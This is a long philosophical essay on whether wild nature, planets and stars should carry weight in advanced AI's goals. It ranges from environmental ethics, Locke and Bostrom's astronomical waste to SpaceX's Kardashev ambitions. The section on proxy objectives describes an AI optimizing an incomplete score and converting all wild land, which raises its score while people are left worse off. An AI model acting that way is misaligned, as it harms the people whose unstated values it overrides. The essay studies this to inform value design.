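# Should unconverted nature carry weight in the long-term values of advanced AI?

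## What is unconverted nature, and why would an AI's values need to mention it?

Unconverted nature means the ecosystems, planets, moons and stars that nobody has reshaped or used up for a purpose. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it has any claim to stay as it is. AI makes this disagreement practical because whoever builds a very powerful AI system has to decide what it should aim at, and that choice could determine what happens to the unconverted nature that remains.

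In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute pose the question through a thought experiment called the cosmic genie. Humans find a genie that will grant exactly one wish. It can do anything the laws of physics permit, as fast as they permit, throughout the accessible universe (the part that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach). It can send spacecraft to the planets of other stars, make dead planets habitable, or take planets apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of structures that collect a star's light. But it cannot do its own moral reasoning. Humans can ask it to maximize expected utility or follow some other framework that they spell out, but not to do whatever is right. Anything they care about therefore has to be in the wish.

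Nearly all of this power is hypothetical. Baum and Owe don't forecast when it might arrive, and they accept that real technology may be much less powerful than the genie. Nobody has terraformed or dismantled a planet, and humans have sent only five probes towards the stars. Today's AI agents act mostly through software. In the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, as suited to complex coding and professional work, such as tracing a bug across several services and testing a fix. Another of its models, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, supports multistep research in the life sciences. But an agent that helps to plan a mine or a solar farm already deals with a small part of the genie's question.

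### One forest, four views

Conversion means turning natural matter, land or energy into something that somebody builds or manages for a purpose. It comes in degrees, and influence alone doesn't count. Smoke from a distant factory changes a forest without converting it, whereas a timber plantation is converted even though its trees are alive. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, point out that English speakers often reserve the word "nature" for things that humans have not affected, as if humans were not part of nature. "Unconverted" avoids this problem because it describes what people have done with a place and leaves open whether people are part of nature.

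Suppose a town could replace the old forest on the slope above it with solar panels. The forest holds back floodwater, and the townspeople like to walk in it. Deer and owls live there, along with a species of moss that grows nowhere else.

The flood protection gives the forest instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it leads to. A concrete dam that did the same job would replace that value in full. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness, and no dam could make up for losing it. People who agree on every fact about the slope can still disagree about where in the forest the intrinsic value lies, if there is any:

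- **Anthropocentrism** is the view that only humans matter for their own sake. The case for the trees then rests on floods, timber and walks.
- **Sentientism** is the view that all and only beings able to feel matter for their own sake. The deer and the owls now count, but the trees count only as their home. If the town could move every animal to an equally good wood, a sentientist would have no further complaint on the animals' behalf.
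- **Biocentrism** is the view that every living thing matters for its own sake. Felling a tree destroys something of value even if no animal notices.
- **Ecocentrism** is the view that wholes such as species and ecosystems matter for their own sake. An ecocentrist minds the end of the rare moss far more than the death of as many plants of a common kind, and may favour shooting some deer if their browsing stops the forest from renewing itself. A sentientist will find that hard to accept.

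All four might oppose the solar panels. They differ when the panels bring people a large enough benefit, or when somebody offers a substitute for what the town would lose.

### From forests to galaxies

The forest belongs to the smallest of three scales, the wild places on Earth. Each of the four views gives a reason to protect something at this scale, and conversion is already under way.

Apart from Earth, the planets and moons of the Solar System host no known life, so sentientism and biocentrism give no direct reason to leave them alone. An anthropocentrist can argue for preserving them for science and scenery. An ecocentrist has to extend a view about ecosystems to cover bare rock, as some philosophers do.

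Beyond it lie the other stars and galaxies. Baum and Owe cite estimates of 10^11 to 10^12 stars in the Milky Way and as many galaxies in the universe. If the Milky Way is typical, that makes somewhere between 10^22 and 10^24 stars, of which only some are within reach. Almost everything that an advanced civilization could ever convert is out there. A rule to preserve "nature", drafted with forests in mind, would put nearly all of it off limits if an AI applied the rule literally. A rule about forests alone would leave nearly all of it unmentioned. (Baum and Owe's own proposal treats the scales differently, keeping Earth and its surroundings and remaking the rest.)

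### Why silence is not neutral

One argument for leaving nature out of an AI's goals is that doing so would avoid taking a side on what a moon is worth, which people can't agree on.

Leaving something out of an AI's objective has the same effect as valuing it at zero. A strong optimizer searches for the plan with the highest score. If the score leaves out a forest, and using the forest's land could raise the score, then the best plan uses the land, even if the AI has no hostility to forests. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses this point mathematically.

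In this model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The human's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. A physical constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy for U that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, its highest feasible value.

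Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one of those attributes were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would loosen the constraint and leave room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the supposed final state would not have been the best one.

An example with three attributes shows how this affects the people involved. Suppose homes (h), power stations (p) and wild land (n) share 54 units of land, so that h + p + n ≤ 54, and none can fall below zero. People value all three, but each additional unit of any one adds less value than the last: U = √h + √p + √n. The designers, who find wild land hard to measure, tell the AI to maximize √h + √p. Here is one path the AI could take.

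| Homes | Power stations | Wild land | Score the AI maximizes | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| 25 | 25 | 4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 27 | 27 | 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

At first the AI helps people by converting wild land, since they had more of it than they would have chosen. Past the second row, further conversion harms them, but the score doesn't show this because it keeps rising. Converting the last four units of wild land adds 0.4 to the score and leaves people 1.6 worse off.

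In this example the damage stops at 10.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the damage can be unlimited when, for every level of utility u, the feasible states at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds and the minimum level of some unmentioned attribute is low enough, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to u or below, however low u is. The condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. It holds, for instance, when utility and the constraint are both sums over attributes, each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses, and the amount of resources used per unit never shrinks towards zero.

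The first theorem does not depend on the human's utility, so wild land falls to its minimum whether or not anyone values it. Utility matters only in judging whether that outcome is a loss, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell count only losses to the human. An ecocentrist would see a loss even if the humans in the model felt none. So an AI that leaves nature out of its score acts like a person who gives nature no intrinsic value, rather than staying neutral between the rival views.

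This result depends heavily on its assumptions, though. One is that more of what the proxy measures always raises the score, so the AI never has a reason to stop. An AI told to house ten million people and then stop could leave the rest of the land alone. The constraint also makes every attribute compete with every other, but a forest can protect the homes counted in the score from floods. The AI then has an instrumental reason to keep the trees, at least until it can build a cheaper dam. Another assumption is that the proxy never changes. Regularly revising it can help, provided the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the human can gain if the AI keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level.

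Adding nature to the list may not be enough either. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, whether programmers write them by hand or a system learns them from human choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing such an objective brings about a catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as a result worse, by the designer's own standards, than a safety threshold set no higher than what an agent could achieve with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. To avoid catastrophe, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want or limit the agent's capabilities. If that is right, a single clause about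 forests would supply little of the information needed. This is a reason to doubt that a longer list would solve the problem, but it is not a reason to think that leaving nature out would.

### What AI ethics and AI developers have written

For years, most work on AI ethics ignored nonhumans. In 2021, Owe and Baum searched the literature for moral consideration of nonhumans, by which they meant valuing nonhumans for their own sake. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their paper, reports that they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, or in 40 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can think across a wide range of subjects). Two anthologies did little better: 38 of the 44 chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* ignored nonhumans,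 as did 13 of the other book's 17. The only nonhumans that received dedicated attention in the two books were AI systems, not animals or ecosystems.

These counts are now dated, and they measure what people wrote, which is only loosely tied to how any system behaves. Baum and Owe later called on environmental ethicists to work on AI. Some of the topics they propose are familiar, such as AI's energy use and its applications in conservation. A less familiar one is which principles people should build into the machines themselves. They think the usual answer, alignment with human values, may be too human-centred, though they concede that the alternatives may be hard to implement. They also believe that the neglect of nonhumans is mainly an oversight, partly because colleagues in AI ethics have generally welcomed their contributions. That is weak evidence, since welcoming a paper is much easier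 than changing what a system aims at.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains them towards it. In the overview of an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) set itself the goals of benefiting "all of humanity" and preventing serious harm to "users or others", and drew red lines concerning human safety and human rights. Neither the goals nor the red lines mention nature. The company replaced that text on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care.

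None of the five values mentions nature by name, though some could be read to cover it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". A reader could take "those affected" to include the deer on the slope, but less easily the moss. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the changes from the previous text and judged the two versions philosophically and practically similar. He was not looking for nature in particular, but a new commitment to it would have been a notable change.

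The guidance on side effects may matter more for the forest than any of the five values. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company has wanted agents since September 2025 to minimize and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible approaches and favour minimal disruption. The October 2026 update revised this guidance further. An agent following such a rule would act much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which leaves unmentioned attributes where they were, so the rule can protect a forest without naming one. For example, an agent planning a road would have some reason to route it around the trees.

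But the rule covers only side effects. If the town asks for a plan to clear the slope, clearing it is the task, and the forest's survival depends on whether the people giving the instructions, or the company that trained the model, happen to care about it.

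## Why do some hold that unused resources are wasted?

A town may vote to clear the slope because it sees idle land as a loss. Philosophers have made similar arguments for centuries, and some now apply them to the stars.

### Locke on land left to nature

The English philosopher John Locke wrote in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that land "left wholly to Nature" is rightly called waste. His chapter on property tries to explain how one person can own a field if, as he believed, God gave the Earth to all people in common. Locke argues that people own themselves and their labour, so when they work on something that nobody owns, they join something of their own to it and make it theirs. Whoever gathers acorns under an oak owns them from the moment of gathering, and whoever ploughs an unowned field comes to own it.

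Locke limits what people may take from nature in two ways. They must leave "enough, and as good" for others, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso, and they may not take more than they can use before it spoils. If the grass in a fenced field rots on the ground, the field counts as waste despite the fence, and somebody else may take it over. Both limits protect other people rather than the natural state of the land.

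Locke considers land that nobody works to be waste because it yields so little. He estimates that an acre of farmed land provides ten times as much for human life as an equally good acre lying in common, then says that a hundred times is nearer the truth. So he argues that a farmer who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. Locke means those acres for other people to use, though a conservationist could use the same arithmetic to argue for leaving them wild. He thinks that God gave the world for human benefit and can't have meant it to remain "common and uncultivated". What he calls the "intrinsick value" of things depends only on their usefulness to human life, so philosophers today would call it instrumental value.

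Locke's main example of waste is America. He asks whether a thousand acres of wild woods there support their inhabitants as well as ten acres of Devon. He holds that a hunter owns the deer he kills but gains no title to the forest he hunts in. He also holds that nobody may enclose an English common without the commoners' consent, but he extends that protection only to countries with government, money and commerce. He describes inland parts of America as vacant.

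English colonists and their defenders could use this reasoning against peoples who did not farm as Europeans did. Arneil (1996), in *The Wild Indian's Venison*, argues that Locke's chapter on property is both a philosophical account and a defence of England's claim to American soil. Other scholars doubt that colonial officials relied on it much, and point out that Locke rejected conquest as a way to take property. Whatever its influence, the chapter shows a weakness in the idea of waste. Locke judged the woods by what an English farmer would want from them, so land that people already lived from looked almost empty.

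### Bostrom's calculation

Locke compares ways of providing for people who will exist anyway, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), considers people who will exist only if somebody uses the resources. Stars give off energy that supports nobody but could have supported lives. Once that energy has spread out as faint heat, it can do no more work.

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars.
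2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization could use one star to power about 10^42 computing operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little. One star could therefore run 10^25 simulated people at a time, and the supercluster 10^38.
4. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 potential lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is roughly 10^29.

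For readers who doubt that a simulated person could have experiences, Bostrom repeats the calculation with 10^10 biological humans around an average star. That gives 10^23 people at a time, and a loss of over 10^13 potential lives per second.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already published a far larger estimate in 2002. According to Bostrom, Ćirković used the rate at which entropy (roughly, disorder) increases in the supercluster to estimate a loss of at least 10^46 lives per century. Bostrom wanted a lower bound and thought this estimate was too high because it assumes that people could use all the lost order, which no known technology comes close to doing.

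All these figures depend on technology that nobody has built. But they would still be enormous if they were a million times too high, so the argument depends more on its premises about value than on the exact figures.

One premise is that the extra lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because most people think ordinary lives today are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. He also assumes that value adds up across people, so a happy life counts just as much no matter how many other happy people exist.

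The remaining stated premise is that a good life counts about the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom says the argument still works with some discounting of the future, but it doesn't work with much. At a steady discount of 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10^-43 of a life today, and 10^38 such lives count for far less than one life today. Many of the lives in question would come much later, since even light takes tens of millions of years to cross the supercluster. Someone who accepts the argument therefore needs a discount rate that is extremely close to zero or falls over time. Utilitarians usually reject discounting of this kind, so they can easily accept the premise.

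The calculation also assigns zero value to unconverted stars, as the AI in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does. Anyone who thinks that an unconverted star matters for its own sake would have to subtract something for each star converted, and justify the amount.

### Delay and permanent loss

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, even if each second of delay loses 10^29 lives. A delay loses only the lives that would have been lived during it, but an existential catastrophe would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it can achieve, so everything that would have come afterwards would be lost.

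In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by more than 10 million years. A simple model gives a similar figure. Suppose the stars could support good lives at a steady rate for T years. Waiting d years loses a fraction d/T of the total, and cutting the risk of never starting by p gains a fraction p, so the two balance when d = pT. If T is one billion years and p is 0.01, d is 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so the true figure is higher.

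In the same model, a year's delay loses one billionth of the total. Never using one star in a hundred loses a hundredth, as much as delaying the use of every star by 10 million years. So the huge number of lives per second is little help in deciding whether a civilization should pause before converting anything, and permanent reserves need a separate argument about their size.

Delay also affects energy and matter differently. Sunlight that nobody collects today is gone, while the iron in an asteroid will still be there in a million years. Under *On Eating the Sun*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong about taking the Sun apart, one commenter argued that environmentalists should want this done as soon as possible, because machines can be turned back into raw material but burnt hydrogen can't be recovered. Another replied that environmentalism means letting things work as they naturally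 do. The first commenter wants to conserve the Sun's fuel, while the second wants to leave the Sun itself alone.

### What were the stars for?

People normally call something a waste when it fails to serve its purpose. Heating an empty room is wasteful because somebody pays for the heat to keep people warm. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" opens with the image of suns heating empty rooms, but nobody made those suns to keep people warm. Locke could say what land was for because he believed that God had given it to people to use. Anyone who doesn't share that belief needs another basis for calling unused resources wasted.

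In the subtitle of "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calls the loss an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative that somebody gives up. If using a star would have made the world better, leaving it unused made the world worse than it could have been, even if the star has no purpose of its own. This is a good reply to the objection that only things with a purpose can be wasted. But the word "waste" can't settle whether to convert the star, because that depends on whether conversion is better after counting whatever the star is worth in its natural state.

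For unused resources to be wasted, someone must also be able to use them. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that leaving the Sun alone would "throw away" more resources than anyone ever had. Another asked whether anyone was doing anything with the distant galaxies supposedly at stake, which might take billions of years to reach. Leaving those galaxies unused is still a loss if choices made now affect whether anyone gets there, but the loss has to be multiplied by the chance that someone would.

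### People who never exist

In Locke's example, letting fruit rot harms the neighbour who would have eaten it. It is harder to identify anyone harmed by an unused star. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) discusses person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Jan Narveson's slogan for these views is that morality favours making people happy, not making happy people. John Broome gives an argument for part of this. If living were better for a person than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for that person. But if the person had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for.

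Bostrom replies that people alive today might themselves benefit. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension, or a similar leap in technology, below about 1%. Some living people might then survive long enough to use the resources of other stars. If they could also expand their minds and live for billions of years, they might keep gaining from more resources without levelling off. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have a reason to want colonization, and speed would matter more to them than it does in Bostrom's own argument, because people who die before colonization would gain nothing from it.

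This helps less than it appears to. Dividing the supercluster among the roughly eight billion people alive would give each of them over a thousand stars. Losing the thousandth star is a large loss only if a person can keep benefiting from resources at that scale. Bostrom says only that a sharp decline in benefit is not obvious.

Gottlieb prefers to soften the person-affecting view because he finds it implausible that creating a happy person adds nothing. He suggests that even a moderate version, which gives new lives some weight, leaves an astronomical amount at stake. He uses an estimate of 10^15 expected future people. If each counted for only a thousandth as much as a living person, they would still outweigh everyone alive by more than a hundred to one. However, the estimate comes from giving humanity a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years at about 10 billion people per century,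 which is roughly today's population. Those people could all live on Earth, so although the estimate is a good reason to avoid extinction, it doesn't show that anyone needs to convert the stars.

The full argument for waste works best with totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. Totalism implies the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Gottlieb is not much troubled by this, because intuitions about such cases may be unreliable and mathematical results show that every rival theory also conflicts with some strong intuition. Gottlieb observes that one rival, averagism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, also makes the far future very important, since future people would dominate the average. But doubling the population at the same level of welfare leaves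 the average unchanged, so an averagist can care a great deal about how well future people live without counting an unused star as a loss.

### Would the extra lives go well?

Bostrom says that an advanced civilization would be *able* to make lives worth living, but this ability doesn't guarantee that it would. Gottlieb gives the example of factory farming. Few people want the animals to suffer, but they do because factory farming is the cheapest way to produce meat.

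Gottlieb uses two ratios from David Althaus to judge whether expansion is good on balance. The first is a moral judgment about how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Althaus suggests imagining a new world in which 100 people suffer extremely and x others live in a utopia, and asking how large x must be before creating that world is acceptable. Someone who answers 100,000 requires 1,000 blissful lives for each terrible one. The second ratio is a forecast of how much happiness and suffering the future will contain. If settling space would produce 500 blissful lives for each terrible one, someone who requires 1,000 should oppose it, and someone who requires only 100 should support it. The strictest negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, would not accept any ratio.

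Several writers expect expansion into space to go badly. Daniel Deudney argues that it would encourage war and tyranny, weaken restraints on dangerous technology and split humanity into groups that see one another as aliens. The ability to steer asteroids away from Earth could also be used to make them hit it. Distance makes these dangers harder to manage. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, drawn from historical empires, that a government can hold together only if a message can cross its territory within about three months. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years.

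Gottlieb answers some of this. Bases across the Solar System would let defenders reach more asteroids sooner, so the total danger from impacts might fall even if deliberate attacks became more likely. Raising farm animals in space would be impractical, which could speed up the development of meat grown without them. His main argument is that a single disaster is less likely to kill everyone if people live in several places that aren't exposed to the same disasters. He accepts that misaligned AI may be an exception because it could reach every settlement.

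That is a serious argument for settling space but a weaker one for using everything in it, because the first few independent settlements provide most of the protection and the ten-thousandth adds very little.

The disagreement is clearest in a case that Gottlieb takes from Marko Kovic. In it, ten billion people live on Earth roughly as they do today. Two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and half a million on Mars are even sicker from radiation. Gottlieb replies that as long as the settlers' lives are worth living, most theories other than strict person-affecting views rank this world above one without them. That follows if the number of worthwhile lives matters, but anyone who already doubts totalism will see the case as further reason to doubt it. Gottlieb supports settlement only "if pressed", and without much confidence.

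### Value that levels off

Perhaps the first million worlds would contain nearly everything worth having, such as science, art, friendship and many different ways of life, and the next million would mostly repeat it. Each additional world would then add less value. Bostrom mentions diversity as a good that might diminish in this way. He replies that his conclusion still holds as long as some significant part of the good keeps growing with the number of worlds.

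An example shows that both points are right. In it, linear value grows in proportion to the number of stars converted, and diminishing value grows with the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Converting all 10^13 stars is worth 100 points in each case. In the last column, 90 of those points come from diminishing value and 10 from linear value.

| Stars converted | Linear value | Diminishing value | Mixed value |
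|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One in ten | 10 | 92 | 84 |
| One in a thousand | 0.1 | 77 | 69 |

On the mixed view, a civilization that leaves nine in ten stars alone loses 16 points, compared with 90 on the linear view. The mixed view's loss is a much smaller share of what the civilization could achieve, but Bostrom's point is that a sixth of an astronomical total is still an astronomical loss. His reply also grows stronger with scale. With a hundred times as many stars, the diminishing part would rise only from 90 to 104, while the linear part would rise from 10 to 1,000. Even if linear value is given only a modest weight, it therefore dominates once the region is large enough, and Bostrom notes that the supercluster holds only a small part of what a civilization could colonize.

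### Who wants to use the Sun?

Elon Musk is probably the most prominent person calling for a civilization to use energy on this scale. He runs SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. In its investor prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX looks forward to a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that reaches Kardashev Type II. The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the power they harness, and a Type II civilization uses the full output of its star.

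In a June 2026 conversation, Musk called the power a civilization harnesses one of the most objective measures of its progress (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). Humans use much less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, which he described as "totally pathetic", and he said his goal is a millionth. In February, he had presented a million satellites carrying AI computers as a first step towards Type II (quoted in Universe Today). The merger announcement referred to making "a sentient sun" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars" (reported in Fortune, 2026).

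The near-term plans convert much less than this language suggests. Using a millionth of the Sun's output would leave the rest of its light unaffected, and satellites can collect sunlight without changing the Sun. Mining would change the Moon more directly. Fortune's *Pure insanity* (2026) describes SpaceX's plan to mine lunar soil for aluminium, titanium and silicon, build satellites there and launch them with an electromagnetic track. But a civilization that expands perpetually has no obvious point at which to stop converting nature.

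SpaceX gives its investors practical reasons to expand into space. A species on several planets is harder to wipe out, and power from space could meet AI's demand for electricity while sparing Earth's grids and environment. So part of the case for converting space is that it would relieve pressure on nature on Earth. That claim is about costs and engineering, not about whether an unused star is a loss.

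The Kardashev scale measures power, not how well anyone's life goes, so it doesn't supply the missing argument either. A Type II civilization of unconscious machines would rank as high as one of conscious beings, but by Bostrom's count it would support nobody. Business Today's *Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power* (2026) reported another June post, in which Musk predicted that using a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would yield "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". Intelligence isn't welfare either, unless whatever has it can also feel. Musk's phrase about consciousness is closer to Bostrom's view, though it would still need the premise that more conscious life is better.

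Others want technology to advance faster on more general grounds. The physicist Guillaume Verdon created the best-known such movement, effective accelerationism, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos (introduction to Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, December 2023). On LessWrong, one commenter called eating the Sun "our destiny" and would be sad if it never happened, but hoped that people would do it ethically. Another thought that no democracy would vote for it, since most people will want to keep living on Earth under the real Sun.

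*On Eating the Sun* predicts, without recommending it, that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years, because the Sun holds almost all the matter and energy within four light years. A single coordinated civilization might hesitate because the choice is hard to reverse, but the post predicts that it would go ahead anyway. If several powers compete, each has a strong incentive to take the resources before its rivals do, even if none of them thinks an unused Sun is a waste.

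## Does wild nature have value if nobody benefits from it?

The argument that unused resources are wasted depends on the assumption that a star or a forest has value only for the lives it could support. Philosophers have tested that assumption by imagining cases in which nobody is left to benefit and asking whether what happens to nature still matters.

### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that wild nature has no value if nobody benefits from it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he finds that nothing people ordinarily call good seems good apart from human existence, or at least "some consciousness or feeling". When people call beauty objective, he takes them to mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without any mind. An artist may work without thinking about who will see the result, but Sidgwick believes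 the work is worth doing only because somebody could see it. He says nobody would think it rational to aim at natural beauty that no human being could ever contemplate.

G. E. Moore replied that he did think it rational. In section 50 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks readers to imagine the most beautiful world they can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in or seen either world, or ever could. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist. If he is right, Sidgwick's principle fails, because beauty makes a world better even when nobody enjoys it.

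To find out whether a thing has intrinsic value, Moore imagines it existing entirely by itself and asks whether its existence would be good. He calls this the method of isolation. When he compares two worlds that people will never reach, neither can be useful to them, so any difference in value between the worlds has to be intrinsic.

Moore claims very little for the result. He says that in any real choice, an action might also affect conscious beings, and some of those effects will always matter more than beauty that nobody sees. Later in the book he calls the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. By that standard, an unseen star would have almost no value compared with the 10^25 people Bostrom thinks its energy could support. Moore also doesn't ask anyone to leave nature alone. He thinks that if nothing better than beauty were attainable, people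 would have a duty to make the world more beautiful, which might well mean remodelling a drab planet.

Moore later gave up even this modest claim, as *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) describes. In his *Ethics* of 1912, he wrote that nothing seems to be intrinsically good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience, a view close to Sidgwick's. His change of mind doesn't refute the original argument, but it does show that the person who devised the two worlds came to doubt what he had thought they proved.

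### The last man

Nobody will ever have to choose between Moore's worlds, but in 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) described a case in which someone has to decide how to act. The last man alive after the collapse of the world system sets about killing every living thing he can, animal or plant, painlessly if possible. Routley holds that the man acts wrongly.

Routley argues in three steps against what he calls the freedom principle, the principle that people should be able to do as they wish, provided that they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. He considers it a core principle of Western ethics. He took the wording from a 1972 book on economic growth, which presented it as the liberal philosophy of the Western world.

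1. If the freedom principle is true, the last man may do what he does.
2. He may not.
3. So the freedom principle is false.

The story is designed to rule out harm to others. No other people are alive and none will be born, so the man harms nobody in the sense the principle intends. He kills the animals painlessly, so even someone who counts animals among the "others", but objects only to their suffering, has no objection on their behalf.

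The man might seem to be acting out of spite, so Routley adds a case without it. Radiation has made a large population infertile, and they know they are the last people. They humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep everyone employed so that they don't brood on their extinction. Routley thinks they behave badly too. An early discussion by the philosopher J. Baird Callicott described them as acting from bitterness, but Lamb points out that this defeats the purpose of the example. The last people benefit from the destruction, so readers have to weigh a real human benefit against whatever disappears with the forests. Readers can also side with them much more easily than with the last man.

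Lamb shows that even if the judgment about the last man is sound, less follows from it than many environmental philosophers have assumed. Any ethical system that contains the freedom principle would need revising, but nothing in the three steps explains *why* the act is wrong. Routley's 1973 paper doesn't mention intrinsic value. He tentatively suggests amending the principle to rule out acts that would harm other people if those people were placed in the environment, and to forbid wiping out species. A rule about hypothetical harm could make the last man's act wrong even if no tree had any value for its own sake. Routley calls the suggestion "none too adequate" and says it may be better to scrap the principle.

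Concluding that nature has intrinsic value because the last man acts wrongly requires a further premise, that his act could be wrong only because it destroys something valuable for its own sake. Richard and Val Routley supplied this premise in 1980, when they wrote that the last man destroys "things of value". Other philosophers agree that he acts wrongly but give different reasons.

### Value in organisms and in ecosystems

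Drought can harm a tree, and rain can help it, without the tree feeling anything. Paul Taylor, the best-known defender of biocentrism, argues from this that every organism has a good of its own and so deserves respect for its own sake. On his view, the last man wrongs each organism he kills.

Taylor admits that somebody could agree that a plant has a good of its own and consistently deny any duty to protect it. In 1981 he filled this gap by saying that people have good reasons to ascribe worth to living things. In his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*, he held instead that this worth exists whether or not anybody ascribes it. Callicott (1995), in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, objects that Taylor asserts the later claim without arguing for it.

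Donald Scherer's comparison of three imaginary planets, summarized in Attfield's *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008), offers some support for the view that moral standing extends to all living things and no further. Lifeless has no organisms. Flora has organisms that photosynthesize, repair themselves and reproduce, and those on Fauna can also move and perceive. Scherer finds nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying Lifeless, but expects most people to judge differently about Flora, even though nothing there can suffer. He relies on readers' intuitions rather than a survey, and Attfield grants that some people don't share the judgment. For those who do, sentientism, the view that only beings that can feel have moral standing, is too narrow.

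Biocentrism has trouble with a different feature of the last man's act. He ends species and ecosystems as well as individual lives, and if individuals are all that count, the last moss of a rare kind matters no more than any other moss. Holmes Rolston puts value in the system. Rolston (1975), in *Is There an Ecological Ethic?*, begins with health. Medicine describes what keeps a body well, but "you ought to obey the laws of health" follows only if you ought not to harm yourself. Much of what people call ecological morality works the same way:

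- Life on Earth depends on ecosystems that recycle their materials.
- People ought to preserve human life.
- So people ought to recycle.

The moral premise here is an old one about humans, and ecology supplies only the facts. Rolston wants ecology to affect the moral premise too. He follows the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who held that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. On this view, the duty to recycle rests on a duty to preserve the ecosystem's integrity. That duty depends on the judgment that an intact ecosystem has value. Rolston concedes that no research could verify this judgment, but he thinks people who study ecosystems discover integrity and beauty there rather than merely imposing them.

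In later work, Rolston adds that neither "instrumental" nor "intrinsic" quite fits an ecosystem. A warbler eats insects as a means and defends its own life as an end. The forest that produced the warbler isn't a tool and has no single life to defend. *Værdi i nature og værdiens natur*, an essay in Danish, describes ecosystems as "able to generate value". The last man destroys both the organisms and the process that made them, which explains why killing everything seems worse than the sum of the deaths.

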